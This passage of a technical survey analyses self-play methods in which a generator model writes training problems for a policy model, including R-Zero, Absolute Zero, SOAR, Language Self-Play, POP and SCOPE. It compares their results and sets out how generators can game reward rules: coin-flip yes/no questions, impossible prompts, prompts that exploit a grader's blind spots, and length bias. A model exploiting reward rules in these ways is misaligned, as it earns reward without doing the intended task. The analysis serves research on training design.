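Suppose the generator writes four problems, which the policy solves 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. GRPO reinforces the problems with above-average rewards. If the generator is rewarded when the policy fails, these are the 0% and 10% problems. Under Absolute Zero's rule, they are the 10% and 50% problems. Under R-Zero's rule or learnability, only the 50% problem is above average.

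ReverseGen (2024) was an early example of rewarding a generator when a language model fails. It trained the generator to write prompts that drew unsatisfactory responses from a target model. This kind of reward is highest for prompts the target model always fails, which are useless for training. It is equally high for questions that make no sense, so it is safe only with a separate check that each question has an answer.

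*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero for problems the policy never solves. The paper describes its rule as giving the most reward to problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to problems with the lowest success rate above zero. In practice, sampling moves the highest average reward towards moderate difficulty, because the program estimates the success rate from a limited number of attempts, and a very hard problem will often have no successes and get no reward. With n attempts, the average reward for a problem with true success rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26%, where the average reward is 0.65. A problem with a success rate of 1% gets only 0.07 on average. More attempts would move the peak towards harder problems, so the number of attempts affects what the generator learns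 to write.

R-Zero's rule and learnability both peak at one-half. Multiplied by four to match the maximum of R-Zero's rule, learnability gives 0.36 to a problem at 10%, compared with R-Zero's 0.2. Learnability therefore reduces the reward less for problems that are somewhat too hard or too easy. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) justifies a peak at one-half with an earlier result that the distance between the current policy and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting. This lower bound is highest at p = ½, but the actual distance could be larger for a harder problem. The bound also concerns success, whereas R-Zero measures agreement.

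### R-Zero step by step

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a generator (the Challenger) and a policy (the Solver). It uses no seed prompts. Every request to the generator has the same wording, which calls for a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. With the policy frozen, the generator writes batches of questions, and the policy answers each question ten times.
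2. A program finds the most common answer to each question, computes the agreement rate and turns it into a reward.
3. GRPO updates the generator. Steps 1 to 3 repeat for five updates.
4. With the generator frozen, it writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the policy again answers each one ten times.
5. The program keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and stores the most common answer as its pseudo-label.
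6. GRPO trains the policy on the remaining questions for 15 updates. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The next iteration starts with the updated models. The generator's request also calls for a final answer, but the program ignores that answer and uses the policy's vote instead.

Updating the two models in turn gives the generator a fixed target. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a 2025 paper built on R-Zero's code, gives a practical reason for making several updates in a row: a single update hardly changes what the policy can do. The accuracy of its 8-billion-parameter policy falls sharply each time new questions arrive during training, which is expected if the generator keeps finding harder questions as the policy improves.

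The agreement rule alone would let the generator write one good question over and over. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty. The program compares all the questions in a batch with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and puts similar ones in clusters. The penalty for a question is the size of its cluster divided by the size of the batch, and the total reward cannot fall below zero:

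reward = max(0, 1 − 2|a − ½| − cluster size ÷ batch size)

If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, all with an agreement rate of 0.5, each has a penalty of 0.25 and earns 0.75. A question unlike any other in the batch, with an agreement rate of 0.7, earns about 0.59. The copies would score higher than this question until they filled about 41% of the batch. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that the penalty encourages only surface diversity, and only within one batch. Two questions that require the same method but share little wording count as different, and the generator can repeat questions in its next batch without penalty.

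The penalty still improved results in Huang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The full method averaged 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks and 31.2 on tests of general reasoning. Without the penalty, the averages fell to 45.8 and 28.7. Without the filter in step 5, they fell to 47.4 and 26.7, which left general reasoning barely above the 26.3 that the model scored before any training. The filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard. It also removes many ambiguous questions, because the policy's answers to them tend to vary.

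In the main results, the same model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 over three iterations, and its general reasoning average rose from 26.3 to 31.2. The abstract instead gives gains of 6.5 points for mathematics and 7.5 for general reasoning, and the second doesn't match the detailed results. An untrained generator accounted for part of the improvement in mathematics. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in mathematics. Two models descended from Llama gained less, 2.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Performance eventually fell as training continued.

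### Why agreement is not the same as success

R-Zero has no answer key, so it uses agreement among the policy's answers to measure difficulty. This measure can be wrong in several ways. In the invented cases below, the policy answers each question ten times, and the reward leaves out the repetition penalty.

| Case | The ten answers | Agreement rate | Success rate | Generator's reward | What the policy learns |
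|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-learned skill | 5 correct, 5 different mistakes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The correct answer |
| Common misconception | 10 with the same mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since the filter removes the question |
| Popular mistake | 6 with the same mistake, 4 correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | The mistake |
| Ambiguous question | 5 for one reading, 5 for another | 0.5 | Undefined | 1 | Whichever reading becomes the pseudo-label |

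R-Zero treats the question with the common misconception as one the policy has mastered, so it doesn't reward the generator for writing more like it. The reward therefore misses confident, consistent errors, which are among the weaknesses most worth correcting. The popular mistake does more damage because the generator earns a high reward, the question passes the filter, and the policy's four correct answers are marked wrong.

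Questions with few possible answers create another problem. If the policy guesses on a yes-or-no question, at least half of its answers must agree. If it answers ten times by coin flip, the generator earns an average reward of about 0.75, and the question passes the filter 89% of the time. The generator could therefore earn good rewards by writing yes-or-no questions about which the policy knows nothing. The reward rule doesn't prevent this, although asking the generator for competition problems makes it less likely at the start of training.

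Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 200 questions that remained after filtering in each of the first three iterations. The pseudo-labels were 79% accurate in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures of 71%, 56% and 49%. Both models can make mistakes, but measured accuracy fell by at least 16 points in each check.

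Judging by the same 200-question sets, the difficulty nonetheless seems to have been about right. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the model that each set targeted got about half of the questions right: 48% for the starting model on the first set, 53% for the policy after one iteration on the second, and 45% for the policy after two iterations on the third. The filter must explain some of this, because it keeps only questions with middling agreement. The questions also became harder, since the policy after one iteration scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third.

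*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second signal to R-Zero's reward, based on whether several variants of the policy reach different majority answers. This could reveal a mistake that only one variant makes consistently, but not one that they all share, and variants of one policy are likely to share many mistakes.

### Checking answers by other means

**Running code.** Zhao and colleagues avoid majority votes by having the generator write computer programs. Each task in Absolute Zero has a program, an input and an output. The generator writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to obtain the output. The policy then sees two of the parts and has to supply the third:

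- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program produce the given output.
- In induction, it writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description, and Python tests the result on examples it hasn't seen.

Before a task enters training, Python checks that the program runs, doesn't use certain risky packages, and gives the same output twice. The answer to a deduction task is correct by definition because it is the program's output. For abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct, so a task can have several answers. The success rate in Absolute Zero's reward therefore measures how often the solver is actually right. However, every task has to be a program with a predictable output, and the checks only establish that a task is valid, so a program that teaches the model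 nothing can still pass.

Absolute Zero uses one model as both generator and policy. The model starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and builds up a store of valid tasks. When it writes deduction and abduction tasks, it is shown a few earlier ones and told to produce something different. Removing these examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 46.8 to 43.8. Huang and colleagues found that sharing one model works badly when majority votes supply the labels. Their single-model version of R-Zero peaked after one iteration, and its pseudo-labels were less accurate from the start, at 63% compared with 71% for the two-model version. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Labels from code execution would not have this problem, because a model's overconfidence cannot change what a program returns.

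**Voting or unit tests.** Self-Questioning Language Models (Chen et al.) also uses one model for both roles and needs only a topic, such as algebra word problems. For arithmetic and algebra, the majority answer serves as the pseudo-label. The generator earns 1 if the policy's answers partly agree, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. This rule excludes the extremes but doesn't favor any level of agreement in between, so a problem on which only two answers match earns as much as one with an even split.

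For programming, the generator writes five unit tests with each problem, and the policy earns the fraction of tests that its program passes. The generator earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. But if one of the five tests has the wrong expected result, a correct program passes only four, and the generator gets the full reward for its own mistake. Absolute Zero avoids this by running Python to compute the expected results.

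**Retrieved evidence.** *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that answers questions by using a search engine over several steps. The generator starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The question counts as valid if the policy gives the expected answer without searching, using the documents that the generator found mixed with some unrelated ones. The policy then attempts each valid question several times with the search engine but without the documents. A language model judges whether answers match the known one.

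The generator's reward is 1 − p, the plain reward for failure. Lu and colleagues use the document check to stop the generator from exploiting this reward with incorrect questions. The check removes most impossible questions, but it cannot confirm that a question has only one answer. Suppose the generator finds a page about a doctor who founded a clinic in Ohio and asks who founded a clinic there. The policy will name that doctor when it has the page, but when it searches, it may correctly name someone else. That answer counts as a failure and raises the generator's reward. A valid question that the policy never answers correctly also gets the maximum reward.

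Lu and colleagues report consistent improvements across various search benchmarks, both for models new to search and agents with earlier training. Their method still needs a supplied list of answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026), also on search agents, claims that its agents, trained without curated questions or answers, match or exceed strong supervised ones.

### How the results compare

The table gives the main results for the methods that train on mathematics or code. All figures are percentages. The Absolute Zero score averages three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, with equal weight for each subject.

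| Method | What decides the correct answer | Policy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics benchmarks | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | Programming and mathematics | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Programming and mathematics | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | Programming and mathematics | 40.1 | 53.3 |
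| Self-Questioning | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 100 linear-equation problems | 44.0 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning | Generated unit tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 123 Codeforces problems | 32.0 | 39.1 |

Absolute Zero trained only on code, but its models improved most in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming. Part of the rise in mathematics may reflect a low starting point, because base models often score below their ability until they are trained to follow instructions. The general-purpose base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 37.0 for its instruction-tuned version and 38.4 after Absolute Zero training.

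Chen and colleagues tested for a related effect by comparing their method with a baseline that rewards the format of answers. The baseline reached 55.3 on linear equations, so about 11 of the 16 points gained there may have little to do with better algebra. On multiplication, the baseline reached only 82.6, which leaves most of the gain unexplained by format.

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on the same models. R-Zero scored higher in mathematics, with 49.9 to 46.4 on Qwen3-4B-Base and 53.7 to 52.7 on Qwen3-8B-Base. It had an advantage there because its policy practices mathematics directly, while Absolute Zero's policy works on programs. In general reasoning, the two were almost equal on the 8-billion-parameter model, at 34.5 and 34.4, and Absolute Zero led by 16.0 to 11.1 on the smaller Llama-based model. Absolute Zero's exact checking evidently didn't outweigh the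 benefit of practicing the tested subject, but these results can't separate the effects of the checker and the subject.

### Rewarding the generator for the policy's improvement

Rewards based on difficulty assume that a problem of the right difficulty is also useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain a policy is, not whether a problem would improve its use of tools. A policy may be equally uncertain about a standard algebra problem and a tedious sum of twenty large numbers, but practicing the sum may not help with anything else.

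The alternative is to train the policy on the generator's problems and measure whether it improves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They studied a policy that was stuck. From two collections of competition problems, MATH and HARP, they selected those that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts, and they used half for training and half for testing. The generator, a copy of the same model, never sees these hard problems. At each step:

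1. The generator writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers.
2. Four copies of the policy train on each set for ten short updates.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems from the training half.
4. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the policy before training. Every problem in the set gets this reward.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the generator, and the policy returns to its earlier state.

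If the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, one of the improved copies becomes the new starting policy, and the generator then has to improve on that policy. Solving one more of the 64 hard problems raises accuracy by about 0.016, so the threshold is less than one extra problem per copy. Because the signal is this faint, the method trains four copies on each set and averages them.

To test the finished generators, Sundaram and colleagues trained new policies on the hard problems plus 128 problems from each generator. For comparison, they trained other generators to write difficult problems, using almost the same rule as Absolute Zero. The scores below are the percentages of hard test problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, with standard deviations across runs.

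| Problems added to the hard training set | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| None, but four times as many samples per problem | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – |
| 128 from a generator rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| 128 from a generator rewarded for improvement | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| 128 from MATH's own training set | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| All 6,750 from MATH's training set | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

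The improvement reward did better than the difficulty reward on both collections, but results varied considerably. One of the three generators rewarded for difficulty produced problems from which the policy learned almost nothing, which lowered the average. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, the generator trained for improvement on MATH scored 9.0 and the difficulty-trained ones 9.1. A policy's accuracy on a single attempt also remained very low, rising on MATH from 0.5% without added problems to 1.6% with the improvement-trained generator's problems.

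The difficulty-trained generators also wrote a much narrower range of problems, which may be why they did worse. Unlike R-Zero's reward, theirs did not penalize repetition, so the experiment shows a weakness of rewarding difficulty alone. Adding a repetition penalty might have brought their results closer to those of the improvement reward.

Correct answers mattered less than expected. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the problems that led to a new starting policy. It judged 63% of them well-posed and only 33% to have a fully correct answer. One of SOAR's problems asks for the value of x "for the equation f(x) = (x² + 1) / (x − 1)" and gives the answer as 2, though the question has no definite answer. Problems from the difficulty-trained generators had correct answers more often, at 55%, but helped less. R-Zero's mathematics scores likewise kept rising while a third to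 a half of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Imperfect answers may be enough to get a policy to attempt the right kind of reasoning. This may not hold for a policy that already solves most problems of a given kind, since practice helps it less and learning wrong answers can harm it more.

The main obstacle to using SOAR is the amount of compute it needs. Each step trains 16 copies of the policy, so 200 steps involve 3,200 short training runs. One full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. Adding 128 human-written problems from MATH worked at least as well as adding the generator's problems on both collections, so a developer who has suitable easier problems should try those first. Suitability matters, though, because adding 128 human-written problems from HARP itself raised the HARP score to only 8.7, less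 than the generator's problems did.

SOAR also needs a set of hard problems with trustworthy answers, because it rewards the generator only when a set of generated problems, as a whole, improves the policy's accuracy on those hard problems. It doesn't need a checker for the generated problems, so some of them may be incorrect or ambiguous.

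## Generating prompts when no answer can be checked

Most preference data concerns writing, advice and explanation. A program can't check whether a condolence letter or a plan for learning Spanish is correct, so a generator of such prompts has no success rate to target. Recent experiments instead score the policy's responses with a reward model, a pairwise judge or a rubric.

A reward model works on any prompt, which is why eva could use one, but its score comes without reasons.

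AdvGame, a method for safety training, uses a pairwise judge, which is a language model that picks the better of two responses. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 32 responses make 496 pairs. Choosing one response as a reference and comparing the other 31 with it takes 62 comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders in case the judge favors whichever response comes first.

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, such as "names the drug's main side effects". The judge marks each criterion separately, and a program combines the marks:

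score = (w₁b₁ + … + wₖbₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here b is the mark on a criterion and w is its weight. A response that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. In Yu and colleagues' test of misleading comparisons, rubrics made all nine judges more accurate, though two models built specifically as reward models still reached only 65%.

### One model in two roles

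Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, rely on a reward model. They train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both generator and policy. It acts as the generator when its instructions ask for a task that would "stress-test" another language model, and as the policy when it receives the task itself. Each update works as follows:

1. The generator writes several prompts.
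2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
3. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt.
4. Each prompt's advantage is the average score across all prompts minus the average for that prompt.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles at once.

If three prompts have average scores of 6, 4 and 2, their advantages are −2, 0 and +2, so the generator learns to write more prompts like the last one. This is the same as the reward for failure, except that it uses a reward-model score instead of the success rate, and it is still highest for prompts that nobody could answer well. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages gibberish, but it doesn't prevent impossible requests. After 1,000 iterations, the generator wrote a prompt requesting a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using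 only a 12-liter scuba tank. The policy replied that this might be impossible but offered a design anyway, claiming that pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

Kuba and colleagues call this version LSP-Zero. Some of their runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the policy learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

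To prevent this, the full method, LSP, adds a quality reward. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each prompt and response up to seven points, two for a clear prompt and five for a helpful, readable response. The policy's reward is then the sum of the two scores, and the generator's reward is:

average quality score − average reward-model score

Suppose a nonsensical prompt averages 1 on both scores, and a clear but difficult one averages 6 for quality and 2 from the reward model. The generator's reward is 0 for the nonsensical prompt and 4 for the difficult one, so the rule favors clear prompts. But the reward is highest where the two scores disagree most, so the rule can also lead the generator to produce prompts that one of the graders misjudges.

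Kuba and colleagues report that training with the quality reward could continue more or less indefinitely. They also changed reward models, because higher scores from the OpenAssistant model did not lead to better benchmark results. LSP-Zero did not collapse with the Skywork reward model used for their published results, so the choice of reward model may matter as much as the quality reward.

GPT-4o judged each model's answers on AlpacaEval against those of the original Llama model. Ties don't count as wins, so a model no better than the original would win about a third of the time. LSP won 40.6% and LSP-Zero 40.1%. Ordinary GRPO won 40.9% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions that an OpenAI model wrote. The three results differ by a handful of the 805 questions.

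In a second experiment, LSP started from the GRPO model and raised its win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while LSP-Zero lowered it to 40.0%. Much of LSP's gain came from the 80 conversational questions in the Vicuna part of the benchmark, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. The win rate fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries, and Kuba and colleagues suspect that the generator's prompts were too orderly to resemble those queries. They did not continue GRPO on Alpaca for comparison, so additional training of any kind might explain part of the overall gain.

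### POP: rubrics from a document

Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, do without a reward model. (This is a different team from R-Zero's.) In their method, POP, a single model does every job:

1. A program picks a document: a medical article for health questions, a book summary for creative writing, or a web page for general instructions.
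2. The model reads up to 1,024 words of it and writes a prompt and a reference response.
3. The model writes 32 more responses to the prompt without seeing the document.
4. With the document, the reference response and ten of the other responses in view, the model writes up to five weighted criteria. If the document settles a point, the criterion includes the correct answer.
5. The model marks each response 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion.
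6. The best and worst responses become a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal or their lengths differ by more than 100 words.

The document makes grading easier than answering, because the criteria can contain facts that the model didn't have when it wrote its responses. However, POP targets weaknesses only loosely. It discards malformed prompts and those on which all the responses score the same, but it never trains the generator or looks for failures before writing a prompt. For the base model, 1,381 of 4,096 health prompts remained after this filtering.

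Huang and colleagues tested POP on two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model and the one already trained to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base with POP | Instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned with POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 questions | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval (following exact constraints) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
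| Arena-Hard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

Every score rose, though the instruction-tuned model gained less than a point on HealthBench. Training the models to imitate the reference responses gave lower scores in seven of the eight cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing good responses with bad ones. Both versions have 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the gains would change with model size.

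### SCOPE: training the generator as well

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combine rubrics with a generator that learns. Three copies of one model serve as generator, policy and judge, and the judge never changes. In each round:

1. The generator receives a Wikipedia article and a type of task: a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. It runs one to three searches for related material and writes a task.
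2. The judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or that refer to people or things too vaguely to look up.
3. The judge writes three to five criteria from the documents.
4. The policy attempts the task eight times. It can search Wikipedia but doesn't receive the generator's documents.
5. The judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and a program averages the scores.
6. GRPO updates the generator with R-Zero's difficulty rule, which peaks at 0.5, applied to the average score.
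7. The updated generator writes new tasks. The program keeps those with an average between 0.2 and 0.8, and GRPO trains the policy on them.

An average rubric score is a poorer guide to difficulty than a success rate. If a task has four criteria and all eight responses meet the same two, the average is exactly 0.5. The generator gets the full reward, but the rubric scores give GRPO no training signal because they are all the same. Kwan and colleagues justify the rule with a bound on score variation that is highest at an average of 0.5, but the actual variation can be zero. The reward gap would detect this lack of variation.

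The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by GPT-5.4-mini. The last column is for GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts, with rubrics from stronger models.

| Policy | Before training | SCOPE, one round | SCOPE, three rounds | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

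The weaker a model was at the start, the more it gained. The three models are almost the same size, so the results don't show whether larger models would benefit. Some of the first-round gain probably comes from learning the format for making several searches, which the models had not mastered before training. Between the first and third rounds, the models gained another 3.9, 2.7 and 3.4 points.

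Qwen3-8B improved more when the generator kept training. When Kwan and colleagues froze the generator after the first round, the model gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4. Its average rubric score on new tasks also rose to 0.71, a sign that the tasks had become too easy.

Without the checks in step 2, SCOPE's generator drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article, and the policy's final score was 37.4, slightly below where it started. SCOPE reduces the rubric reward for answers over 1,024 tokens to counter the judge's bias towards length. Without this penalty, answers grew until training collapsed, and the score fell to 32.8.

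### How a weak rubric hides a failure

Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model that wrote the rubrics and the model that applied them. Changing the grader from 4B to 32B parameters moved the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Compared with the usual 8B rubric writer, a 4B writer lowered the average by 2.8 points and a 32B writer raised it by only 0.5. The 4B writer's rubrics often left out facts specific to the document, so any response on the right topic could pass.

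One of their tasks is to summarize the events behind David Tuckman's plan for an arena and a basketball team in Bellevue, Washington. The table paraphrases the criteria that the 4B and 8B models wrote for this task. Suppose one response gets the facts right and another, invented for this example, claims that Tuckman proposed a $90 million arena in 1998 to bring professional sport to the city, and later paid $2 million for a team to be its anchor tenant.

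| Rubric | Criterion | Accurate response | Response with made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (4B) | Identifies key events and motivations | Pass | Pass |
| Weak (4B) | Summarizes finances and goals accurately | Pass | Pass |
| Strong (8B) | Includes the 2001 proposal and its $150 million cost | Pass | Fail |
| Strong (8B) | Explains the team's role as anchor tenant | Pass | Pass |
| Strong (8B) | Says Tuckman bought the team for $125,000 in 2003 | Pass | Fail |

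The made-up response would probably pass the weak rubric's accuracy criterion because the grader is given the task, the response and the criterion, but not the document. Unless the rubric contains the right figures, the grader can check the response only against its own memory.

Now suppose that two of the policy's eight responses are accurate and six contain made-up facts. The strong rubric scores the accurate ones 1 and the others 1/3, for an average of 0.5. The accurate responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, and the generator gets the full difficulty reward. The weak rubric scores all eight 1, so the policy gets no training signal against making up facts. SCOPE discards the task as too easy, and the generator learns to avoid similar tasks even though they expose a real weakness in the policy.

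Specific criteria have a drawback too. A good short summary might reasonably leave out the price of the team, but it would lose a third of its score under the strong rubric. Rubrics built from facts reward coverage of a document, which is only part of what makes writing good.

### What documents can and cannot repair

When one model writes the task, the criteria and the answer, the same mistake can appear in all three. If a model wrongly treats two medicines as safe together, it might write a question about them, recommend both in its answer, and write a criterion that rewards the recommendation. Giving the model a document that warns against the combination can prevent this, provided the model interprets the document correctly and includes the warning in the criteria.

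Basing rubrics on the document has a modest measured benefit. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and grade the same pairs of responses. It ranked POP's preferred response at least as high as the rejected one in 85% of pairs when POP's rubrics drew on the document, and in 82% when they didn't. GPT-4o-mini worked from the same documents, which may have increased its agreement with the document-based rubrics. On HealthBench, withholding the document from the rubric writer lowered the score from 29.6 to about 29, a difference within the margin of error.

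POP gets usable labels partly because it compares only the best and worst responses. The model's full ranking of responses correlated weakly with GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.34. These errors would affect GRPO more than DPO on the best and worst responses, because GRPO uses every response's score. Both the rubrics and the grading contributed to the errors. Using GPT-4o-mini for the rubrics raised agreement to 90%, and using it for the grading raised agreement to 93%.

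Grounding a prompt in a document doesn't guarantee that the prompt is sensible. One of POP's health prompts starts with a routine check-up that reveals an abnormal RNA molecule, then asks which enzymes could break it down, "given the context of the paper", but the policy has no access to the paper. The criterion with a weight of 4 requires the names of four bacterial enzymes from it. The rubric is precise and grounded, but the question is unfair and no patient would ask it. SPICE also grounds its questions in documents, but they have short answers that can be checked. A document rarely contains a standard for style, tact or originality, so the model relies on its own preferences.

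Grounding doesn't stop the tasks from drifting over time either. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop in which the generator and the answering model improve by revising written notes, with no change to their weights. The generator writes tasks and rubrics from a given text, but the tasks grew more extreme and less representative of that text. The judge couldn't detect the problem because it graded only the newest tasks. To address this, Si and colleagues save the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round, retest every version of the notes on them, and keep the version that does best on both. This can reveal lost knowledge, but it doesn't correct bad criteria, because the same judge grades the retest by the same rubrics.

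### The missing human labels

Language Self-Play, POP and SCOPE did not collect human preference labels on their generated prompts, and no known study has. Language Self-Play uses human judgement indirectly, through the preference data used to train its reward model. POP and SCOPE instead use rubrics that the model writes itself.

Huang and colleagues came closest to a human check when they applied POP's grading to about 4,000 HealthBench questions, which were written by people and came with rubrics written by experts. POP's preferred response ranked at least as high as the rejected one under the experts' rubrics in 79% of cases, though GPT-4o-mini did the marking. The test used no source documents or generated prompts, so it can't show whether people would agree with POP's labels on the prompts it trains on. Huang and colleagues used existing rubrics because many of POP's health prompts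 require medical knowledge that crowdworkers lack. Collecting human labels for such prompts would mean paying specialists, which would remove much of the saving that generated prompts are supposed to bring.

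## What regret theory says a generator should aim for

Each method so far has its own rule for what the generator should write. eva favors prompts with a large reward gap, R-Zero rewards questions on which half the policy's answers agree, and Language Self-Play rewards prompts on which the policy scores low. Ye and colleagues justify eva's rule with unsupervised environment design (UED), a theory developed for agents that navigate mazes or control robots. UED gives a reason to prefer prompts with high regret, on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result.

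*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, and a program called the teacher fills them in. In the paper's main example, the teacher places a start, a goal and up to 50 walls on a 13 by 13 grid. Each layout is a level, and another program, the student, learns by attempting the levels. For a language model, the levels are prompts, the teacher is the generator and the student is the policy.

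### Three objectives for the teacher

Dennis and colleagues compare three objectives, each of which corresponds to an older rule for making decisions under ignorance:

- **Choose at random.** The teacher ignores the student. This matches Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely.
- **Minimize the student's return.** The teacher looks for levels on which the student earns the least total reward. This matches Wald's rule of preparing for the worst outcome.
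- **Maximize the student's regret.** The teacher looks for levels on which the student could improve most. This matches Savage's rule of minimizing the largest regret.

Regret here is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the current one. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, including Ye and colleagues' paper on eva and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In those papers, regret is negative, and the worst regret is the one furthest below zero.

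Suppose a generator can choose between three prompts, with rewards from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Best achievable reward | Policy's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Improvable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random generator picks each prompt a third of the time. A generator that minimizes the policy's return picks the impossible prompt, which teaches the policy nothing. A generator that maximizes regret picks the improvable prompt. If training then raises the policy's reward on that prompt to 0.85, regret there falls to 0.05, and the easy prompt becomes the better choice.

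Dennis and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. Random walls rarely formed anything like a maze, and the return-minimizing teacher built mazes with unreachable goals. In another test, the teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the return-minimizing teacher could push at full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximizing teacher kept the task possible.

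### Why an equilibrium gives a guarantee

The theory treats training as a zero-sum game in which the teacher gains exactly as much regret as the student suffers. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Let v be the student's regret at such a point. The argument has three steps:

1. The teacher cannot raise the regret by switching to other levels, so the student's regret is at most v on every level.
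2. The student cannot lower the regret by switching strategy, so every other student strategy has an average regret of at least v on the levels the teacher now uses. Its regret on at least one of those levels must then be v or more.
3. No other strategy therefore has a smaller worst-case regret than the student's.

A minimax-regret strategy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove the result for their algorithm using the minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

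They also prove that a minimax-regret student solves every solvable level under two further conditions. One policy must be able to solve all of those levels, and successes must score clearly higher than failures. For example, if successes score between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0, a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there. A policy that solves every solvable level never has a regret above 25, so a student that minimizes its worst-case regret won't fail any of them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the guarantee with similar conditions on rewards.

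The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The teacher maximizes true regret, and the student minimizes the same quantity.
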